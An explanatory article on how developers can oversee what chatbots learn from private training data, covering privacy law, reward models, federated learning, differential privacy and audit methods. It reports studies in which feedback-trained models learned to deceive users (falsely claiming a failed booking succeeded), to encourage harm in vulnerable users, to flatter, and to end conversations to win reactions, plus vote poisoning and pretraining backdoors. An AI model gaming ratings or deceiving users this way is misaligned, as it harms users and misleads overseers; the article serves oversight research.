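# Overseeing what a model learns from data its developers are not allowed to inspect

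## Why are developers kept from reading some training data?

Developers continue to train the language models behind chatbots after release, and some of the training data comes from users' conversations and their ratings of the answers. Much of this data is personal. A conversation may include a diagnosis, a draft contract or an account of a marriage, so developers are often not allowed, or not able, to read the records one by one. Such training data is called non-inspectable data.

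Restrictions on reading training data make it harder for the people responsible for a model's behavior to audit that data. Auditing means examining the data, before or after a training run, to find out what a model is likely to learn from it and whether any of that could do harm. Auditors usually start by reading some of the records. Staff who cannot read them have to use counts, automatic summaries, artificial examples or other substitutes.

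### From a click to a changed model

By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, but clicking the thumbs-down button creates an exception. If an employee clicks it after Claude gives her a wrong correction to a spreadsheet formula, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's and the customer's identifiers, and may train on it, according to its help page for business customers, *Is my data used for model training?* Files that Claude reached through a connector such as Google Drive are excluded unless someone copied their text into the chat. The customer's administrator can switch the button off.

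Anthropic does not describe on that page how a click enters a training run. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer gathers a large number of ratings, each with the conversation it belongs to, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Where users chose between two answers, A and B, the reward model gives each a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

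P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a chance of about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points means about 95 per cent. A lone thumbs-down comes with no second answer to compare it with, so the reward model can instead estimate how likely a thumbs-up was.

The chat model then writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Developers usually combine this reward signal with others, such as automatic tests of whether code runs. The training algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats for many rounds. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chat model to imitate well-rated conversations directly, in which case it trains on users' own text.

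A single rating among millions has almost no effect on the model. The model learns whatever distinguishes, on average, the answers people liked from those they disliked. Often that is accuracy, but it can also be flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them.

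A learned behaviour is a tendency that training produces, whereas misuse is a user's deliberate attempt to get something harmful from the model, such as help with a phishing campaign. The evidence of misuse is usually in that user's own conversations, and the developer can suspend the account. A learned habit of praising weak business plans may be visible only across thousands of conversations, since any one kind reply can be reasonable, and fixing it means changing the data or the reward. Rules on access tend to fit misuse better. In the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic reserves the right to analyse conversations flagged for safety review to improve how it detects breaches of its usage policy and enforces that policy. A chat in which the model flatters someone would not normally be flagged.

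### What the law restricts

Laws, contracts, promises to consumers and a system's technical design can each prevent a developer's staff from reading training records. Laws, promises and most contracts allow exceptions, but if a system never delivers the records to the developer, staff can't read them unless the system is rebuilt.

In Europe the main legal barrier is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers, defines the two GDPR principles that matter most here. Data minimisation means collecting only the data that a specific purpose requires, and purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose for which the company collected it. Neither principle forbids an employee to read a chat, but the GDPR counts reading as processing,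 as it does storage and training, and all processing needs a purpose and a legal ground. A developer that received a conversation in order to answer it therefore has to justify training on it, and separately justify letting an auditor open it. If the auditor could answer their question with a statistic, data minimisation is a reason to give them the statistic instead of the conversation.

Developers usually claim "legitimate interest" as their ground, meaning that the business needs the processing and that this need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Whether this covers AI training is in dispute. On 21 October 2026 the EU member states agreed a position that would settle the matter in developers' favour. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of data protection rules. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new Article 88bis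 would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to reach its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

The European Commission's original proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, a change that would probably have mattered more to auditors. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised records, which carry a code in place of a name, would no longer count as personal data for a company without the means to re-identify the people in them. A developer could then have argued that the GDPR did not stop its staff from reading de-linked chats. The Council chose to keep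 the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to correct them. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Being a chatbot does not by itself make a system high-risk, so most conversation data will fall outside Article 10 even after those dates.

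The same amendment widened a permission in Article 10, which had let providers of high-risk systems process the most sensitive categories of personal data, such as health or ethnicity, where they strictly needed it to find bias. The new Article 4a in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to other AI systems and models, on the reasoning that detecting bias is a substantial public interest. Under the conditions listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data, pseudonymise what they use, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data promptly. The article creates no duty to look for bias, but it is a clear recognition in European law that someone may have to examine private data to find out what a model has learned. It covers bias and would not obviously cover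 a fault such as sycophancy.

American law is less strict. King and colleagues point out that the United States has no general federal privacy law, and that California's privacy law, the most comprehensive at the state level, does not prohibit collecting personal data.

### Contracts and promises

Business customers get the firmest commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on organisations' data unless the organisations choose to allow it. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which companies get by default a level of privacy that consumers must ask for or cannot get. Some customers negotiate zero retention, under which the developer deletes each prompt and answer after delivering the answer, so nobody can read or train on them later. Under other business contracts, the customer can choose to allow training, and a single employee's thumbs-down on an answer can be enough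 to permit it.

Consumers rely on the developer's published policy, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that violates its own. King and colleagues count three cases in which the commission made companies delete both the personal data they had trained on and the resulting algorithms, though none of the three was a large language-model developer. A company can also change its policy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies product launches and regulators' actions as the main occasions for such changes.

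King and colleagues read 28 policy documents from the six developers, which by some estimates hold nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The policies date from May 2025, except for Anthropic's, which includes a change made that autumn.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Retention of chats | Human review |
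|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Policy silent; a notice in the chatbot allows it | Not specified | Indefinite | Notice allows it |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 5 years; 30 days after opting out | Chats flagged for safety |
| Google | Yes | Unclear: listed in the study's summary, but no clear route found in the text | 18 months by default; 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta judges necessary | Not discussed |
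| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Limited | Not discussed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Some indefinite; 30 days for temporary chats | Yes |

The table's entries are less precise than they look. Companies write that they "may" use data, and all six appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The study covers what companies declare, which may differ from what their staff do. Press reports of contractors reading identifiable chats with Meta's assistant are one reason to distinguish the two. Several policies changed during the study, so an entry from 2025 may be out of date.

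Anthropic made the largest documented change. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) reported that Anthropic still trained on consumer chats only if the user opted in or the conversation was flagged, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek trained on them by default. Anthropic's new terms took effect that autumn. The company describes them as letting users choose to allow training, but King and colleagues class them as training by default with an opt-out. The five-year retention period also covers feedback, so if a consumer rates an answer, Anthropic keeps that conversation for as long as it would if the consumer had agreed to training.

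Developers are sometimes allowed to train on text without being allowed to read all of it. Microsoft promises to remove names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. In *Privacy that puts you in control*, OpenAI commits to removing personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". However, Google and OpenAI also tell users that human reviewers may see their conversations, and advise them not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. These two companies can therefore inspect some of the data today, under conditions they set themselves.

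### Designs that keep the data out of reach

Engineers can also build a system so that the developer never holds readable records. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes settings where policy restricts inspection from those where the data "cannot be inspected". Its example of the second is federated learning, which Google developed for uses such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard. A server picks a random set of phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model briefly on its owner's typed text, which stays on the phone, and returns only the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The server combines the updates to improve the shared model, then repeats the process.

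An update can still reveal something about the text behind it. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide each phone's update from the server while still letting the server compute the total. Suppose one phone's update is 3 and another's is 5. The phones agree on a random number, say 40, which the server does not know. The first phone adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The server can learn nothing useful from either figure alone, but their sum is 8, the correct total. Real systems do this across many phones and long lists of numbers, and they can handle phones that drop out midway.

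Chatbots mostly run in data centres because the models are too large for a phone, so users' conversations have to be sent there. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs known code on data its operator cannot view. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of that code, which a user's device can check before releasing the key to the data. King and colleagues mention one company, Tinfoil, that serves AI models this way. The protection depends on the hardware and on the code people approved for the enclave, since approved code that prints out conversations would still expose them.

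These designs restrict reading the records more than they restrict running queries on them. Developers can still write a program that computes some total over the data and have the phones or the enclave run it. But they can't browse the records and notice something they had not thought to ask about.

### Differential privacy

Even a total can expose someone. If a count of users who mentioned a rare disease rises from four to five on the day one person joins, an observer who knows the date has learned that person's diagnosis. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of leak. Let M be a procedure that uses randomness, such as a count with noise added or a whole training run; let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one record; and let E be any set of possible outputs. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

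Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an outcome would have a probability of 1 per cent without your record. With ε = 0.1, adding your record can raise that to at most about 1.1 per cent. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 per cent. With ε = 10, the formula allows the probability to be multiplied by roughly 22,000, so it no longer rules out anything about that outcome. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, perhaps one in a million, for cases in which the limit set by ε fails to hold.

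The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as "one record". If it is one conversation, the guarantee protects each conversation separately, and a person who discussed the same illness in fifty of them has much weaker protection. With δ at zero, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per conversation becomes ε = 5 for all fifty, which allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of up to about 148. User-level privacy avoids this by comparing datasets that differ in everything one person contributed. Augenstein and colleagues use this stricter version in a system that caps the size of each user's update, to limit how far any one person can shift the model, and adds random noise after combining the updates. The engineer receives the model only after both steps.

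Differential privacy limits what outputs reveal about the data but does not restrict who may read the data itself. A company could let staff read every chat and still publish differentially private statistics. Differential privacy becomes part of what keeps developers from inspecting the data when a system withholds the records and releases only protected outputs.

### The case for closing the data and the case for reading it

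Privacy scholars worry about how much people tell chatbots. King and colleagues observe that a medical form records that somebody has HIV, but a conversation may also include how they caught it. Removing names does not solve this, because the remaining details can identify a person or let a model infer what the user never stated. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King gives the example of a user who asks for heart-friendly recipes. The system classes the user as medically vulnerable, and that classification could reach advertisers and insurers. Years of stored chats also attract hackers and government demands. Most users never change a default setting, so not opting out is weak evidence of consent.

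Some opponents object to training itself. In *AI* (2026), a statement from the European privacy group noyb, the campaigner Max Schrems called the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group objected that the text would affect people who were never customers of an AI company. Banning staff from reading the data would not satisfy that complaint, because the model would still learn from it. Fewer people would also know what the model had learned.

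Staff responsible for a model's behaviour want to read its training data because reading uncovers mistakes that nobody predicted. Augenstein and colleagues list the usual reasons engineers inspect data: to check a random sample before training, to look at cases the model got wrong, to see why it serves one group of users badly, to label examples, and to find people whom the training set leaves out. They also cite a survey of faults in deep-learning systems, in which problems with the quality and the preparation of training data were two of the largest categories. If a dashboard shows that approval rose by two points, staff have to read the conversations to find out whether the answers got better or more flattering.

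The two camps are closer than they may seem. King and colleagues recommend filtering personal information out of chats, and they see federated learning, differential privacy and synthetic data as part of a larger remedy. They do not ask developers to train on data they cannot inspect. Augenstein and colleagues, writing as engineers who need to find bugs, argue that none of their tasks requires looking at any particular user's data, since they want to discover something broadly true of the data. That argument is persuasive for a fault that affects a large share of records, but much less so for a harm confined to a few hundred conversations, because a summary protective enough to hide each person might also hide the harm.

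## What harm can a model learn from users' conversations and ratings?

Feedback can teach a model something harmful in three ways. Users may sincerely give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. Training may produce a model that gets high ratings from certain users by misleading them. Someone may also rate answers dishonestly to change how the model behaves for everyone else, which is the only one of the three that requires a person with bad intentions.

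### Honest ratings that reward the wrong thing

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time. If the user later loses a friend because of the advice, the developer will almost never find out, and the answer still counts as a success in the reward signal.

People seem to like some answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. About half read about a dispute in which online commenters had blamed the person asking for advice, then read an AI answer that either sided with that person or agreed with the commenters. The others spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Sycophantic answers made participants surer that they were in the right.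 They also lowered participants' stated willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 per cent in the written disputes and 10 per cent in the live chats. Yet in both experiments participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so the experiments show that ratings can favour sycophancy, but not how training on them would change a model.

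Meta has trained on a signal of this kind, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot put on about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chat model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried, and gave each version to a random group of users for at least a million prompts.

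| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model picked up this correlation. The chat model then began ending conversations that people had not finished, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Honest ratings were enough to cause these problems. Han and colleagues noticed the change partly by reading the chat model's answers, which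 they consider too slow and too coarse a method to rely on at scale.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach by another Meta team, which builds social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team judged users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it used trained annotators' comparisons instead. It used predicted thumbs-up ratings, and predictions of whether the user would carry on chatting, only to help select training examples. Even so, the reward model for user traffic scored one release's answers above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that the chat model has begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

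### A model that learns to win ratings

Meta's model said goodbye too often to users in general, but training can also produce behaviour that depends on the user. Suppose most users reward sound advice, but a few reward encouragement to do something self-destructive. A model would then collect the most reward by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it likes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this in simulation, with models that are small and old by current standards. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used another language model to simulate the users and estimate how satisfied each would be. They labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization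 (KTO). KTO makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, and it needs only single votes, not side-by-side comparisons. They then repeated the cycle with a new batch of conversations from the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted encouragement.

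All the simulated users in those runs were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy and reduced the share of gameable users, eventually to 2 per cent. The model could see user profiles, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The profiles made targeting easier than it might be in practice, but the effect persisted when they did not describe anyone as gullible.

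The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. The model's scores on safety tests improved, but its behaviour in the therapy setting hardly did. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in several settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model began discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was less able to detect. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training on gameable feedback, and did not change at all when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

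No real people took part in these experiments, and simulated users are an uncertain guide to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated conversations and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while the human users were less sycophantic than the models. We can therefore infer little about a live product from the rates that Williams and colleagues report. But the mechanism does carry over. If a small group of users rewards harmful answers and the model can recognise them, training can teach it to give them such answers.

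How easily it finds them depends on details that would be hard to predict. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the same settings and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (weights). Half of the simulated users were gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models learned less targeted harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models learned more targeted harm in general advice and political questions, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72.

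To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting step by step. Casting the model as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results came close to the therapy pattern only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style between gameable users and others. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit reason for caution and at exploiting a faint hint that a user wants validation.

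Safety training does give some protection. Two models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues also used a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which lets a rare harmful answer into the training data. But neither the models' initial answers nor most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked predicted which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark strongly predicted it, but only in the general-advice setting. Testing a model before training it on feedback is therefore a weak substitute for examining the feedback.

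### Users who tamper with ratings

Poisoning means placing records in training data to change what a model learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoning an ordinary user could do with only prompts and votes. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, but can write prompts that sometimes produce a false or unsafe answer, and upvote it when it appears. The researchers assembled 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture, then questioned it without the attacker's prompting.

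| What the votes promoted | Chosen when offered beside the correct answer | Produced in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 65% (5% without poisoning) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% without poisoning) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

For the financial news, the effect became statistically significant at about 100 poisoned votes. When Hillel and colleagues diluted 100 poisoned votes with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

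The spread was narrower than it appears from these figures. The model accepted invented facts mainly when a question presented them, and when answering in its own words it usually fell back on its earlier knowledge. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned, it produced the falsehood in only 16 per cent of open answers. Insecure code was an exception, probably because the model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, and the votes only had to make it prefer the unsafe way. With direct preference optimization, another common training method, the effect fell to roughly 11 per cent in two-option questions and 5 per cent in open answers. The dilution test is also limited because the honest votes concerned other subjects, so no honest user voted against the false claim.

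A much larger experiment on pretraining also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a trigger phrase appears. In this case, the backdoor made the model write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

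A vote gives an attacker much less control than a document does, so it doesn't follow that 250 votes could corrupt any chatbot. Souly and colleagues wrote every poisoned document in full, whereas a voter can only approve or reject what the model produces. Their trigger was also a phrase that ordinary text would hardly ever contain, so the clean data did nothing to correct what the model learned about it. Honest users may well vote on the subject a tamperer has chosen, and their votes could counteract the tamperer's.

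Votes also affect the model less directly. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the effect of preference data on the trained model is harder to predict than that of numerical rewards. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10 per cent of preference pairs produced a backdoor that worked in 30 per cent of tests on one model and 7 per cent on another. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need to inject a large amount of preference data.

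Souly and colleagues repeated their test in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, they again wrote the poisoned answers themselves. They did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training, and in one experiment further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Taken together, the results make it unsafe to assume that a large volume of honest feedback will outweigh a few hundred bad votes, but they do not establish how many votes it would take to change a large commercial model.

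### What a developer loses by ignoring users

To avoid these harms, a developer could discard users' feedback and have another AI model judge the answers, but users notice faults that automated judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints that people had typed during real conversations, for example to point out a mistake. They asked two models to revise the faulty answers, once with the complaint and once without it. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model, and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller.

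Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong automated judge to compare the revisions in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller model's. A developer relying on that judge would often have trained on the wrong revision.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because a language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed with it only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also ran the test on answers they had damaged on purpose, so they knew what the fault was. Agreement on these was good, at 0.81. The complaints still helped, raising the share of faults fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 per cent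 for the smaller. The judge also did better, but it still failed to pick the larger model's corrected answer in 45 per cent of the cases where it should have.

A typed complaint contains far more information than a thumbs-down, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the complaints into a prompt rather than training on them. Their study therefore supports keeping written corrections more clearly than keeping votes. A filter classed about half of the real complaints as unsuitable for general training, many of them because they expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan. A person or program has to separate corrections that hold for everyone from one user's taste, and that depends on the conversation's content.

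### What an auditor has to find

Tampering may involve very few records. If 200 of a million votes were poisoned, an auditor who read 1,000 votes chosen at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. A single account could cast all the poisoned votes, and that pattern could help an auditor find them, but only if the records still show which votes came from the same user. A developer that strips out user identifiers to protect privacy may remove that information.

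Targeted manipulation is concentrated on a few people, so it barely changes an average over all users. A model that treats 2 per cent of users badly and the rest well still has a good overall record. Reading the conversations may not reveal the harm either. The language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges recognised it in the therapy and political conversations, but often missed it in the booking and advice ones. For example, an assistant that asks whether the weather is right for a trip to New York seems considerate, unless the reader knows that the booking tool has just failed.

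When users rate honestly, there may be no bad record to find. A friendly goodbye is a reasonable message, and it is reasonable for a user to react to it with a heart. Han and colleagues saw the problem in the trained model's answers and in counts of the word "bye". They could not have found it by looking at any single rating.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) studied a technique in which a model learns from its own reactions to feedback. The model answers a request, then sees a user's comment and predicts what it would have written had it seen the comment first. Training moves its ordinary behaviour towards that prediction, and the updated model repeats the process. The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the model at first refused or answered safely, and simulated users who praised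 it for refusing. Its compliance with other harmful requests nevertheless rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent. In a variant that trained on answers written after seeing a user's general recommendation, compliance reached 64 per cent.

Someone reading the data might have stopped that run, because the requests were plainly harmful. The researchers therefore repeated it using only harmless requests, with "Excellent" as the comment every time. Compliance with harmful requests rose to 53 per cent, and to 83 per cent when the model trained on answers written with the comment in view. Harmless requests picked at random did not have this effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found requests that did by estimating how training on each one would shift the model towards unsafe answers, using an already misaligned model for comparison. They suggest using the same calculation as a rough filter,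 and a program could run it on records that nobody is allowed to read.

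## How much is lost when nobody can read the data?

Even auditors with full access don't read a million ratings one by one. They use software to sort and describe the records, then read the ones that look strange. A substitute for reading is useful only if it recovers things that these auditors would find and that a test of the finished model would miss. Researchers have measured how well both approaches work but have seldom compared them directly.

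### What readers find in ratings

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a large set of ratings into a short list of plain descriptions, and applies it to seven public datasets in which people compared answers to the same prompt.

A program first converts both answers into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, with about four active for each pair. With so few features, each one tends to represent a recurring kind of difference, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

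Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not match its actual values. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ is the same curve that turns reward-model scores into probabilities. A positive β means people favour the feature even after accounting for length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, or how much more or less often people choose an answer that has the feature.

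The table gives some of their results for three datasets. LMArena is a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, HH-RLHF is an early set of comparisons from Anthropic, and Community Alignment comes from annotators who were asked to start conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
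| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14% | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically, without criticism | +12% | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |

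Several of these figures are ambiguous until someone reads the records. Movva and colleagues looked at examples behind the penalty on refusals at LMArena. Where the feature was strongest, one model had rightly refused a toxic request, the other had often written something unsafe, and people overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Without those examples, the penalty could have meant that visitors reasonably dislike needless refusals.

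Reading the examples had the opposite effect on the sustainability result. They suggested that annotators had marked answers down for bringing up sustainability where it was irrelevant. Without the examples, the result looked like hostility to environmentalism, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

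Knowing which records were at fault also allowed Movva and colleagues to repair the data. A small reward model trained on LMArena's ratings had picked the safe answer on 8.9 per cent of a standard test's safety questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss in other areas. They did not use the reward model to train a chatbot, so the effect on a finished product is unknown.

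Even this kind of reading misses a lot. On average, the features recovered about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing, so reward models learn things from ratings that the descriptions do not cover. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. Their method would therefore be poor at detecting whether users reward confident falsehoods. With only 32 features per dataset, the method would probably never give a separate feature to a few hundred poisoned votes among a million.

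The method matters too. An earlier technique, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to work out the principles behind the ratings. When Movva and colleagues tried it, it missed LMArena's unsafe preferences.

Records that show who gave each rating also let an auditor look for minority preferences. In Community Alignment, most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. An auditor could use the same calculation to look for a minority of users who reward harmful answers, like the gameable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

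Much of this procedure could run on records that staff may not open, because the embeddings and the regression are calculations and a language model writes the descriptions. Staff would lose the chance to read the pairs behind a surprising figure. Movva and colleagues advise users of their method not to skip that step, since a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to.

### Scoring records by their effect on the model

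Developers can also screen training data by measuring how the model responds to each record. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in these activations.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find such a direction, known as a persona vector. The researcher describes a trait in plain language, for example sycophancy. An automated procedure collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, averages each group, and subtracts:

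v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

Adding a trait's persona vector to the model's activations while it writes an answer strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. To screen a training set, a program runs every record through the model and measures how far the activations point along the vector. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, used them to flag training records that would shift a model's character, including some that other filters had passed. A content filter can pass harmless-looking text that pushes the model towards a trait, because it judges how the text looks.

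Because the program produces only a number for each record, nobody has to read the text. The same is true of the calculation Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to pick out harmless-looking requests that made a model less safe. But someone has to name the trait first. An auditor would think to check for sycophancy, but probably not for the habit of saying goodbye too early, which Meta's chatbot learned from users' heart reactions. A high score also doesn't show what caused it. If a conversation scores high for sycophancy, the user may have wanted flattery about a bad business plan or may have asked for a wedding toast.

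### Faults that reading cannot find

Some training data can change a model's character even though a reader would find nothing wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In their design, one language model acts as a teacher. The researchers give it an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the trait, then train a second model, the student, only on the remaining lists of numbers. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's original model and is never given the instruction. Yet after this training, it tends to name the teacher's favourite animal more often than before when asked for its own.

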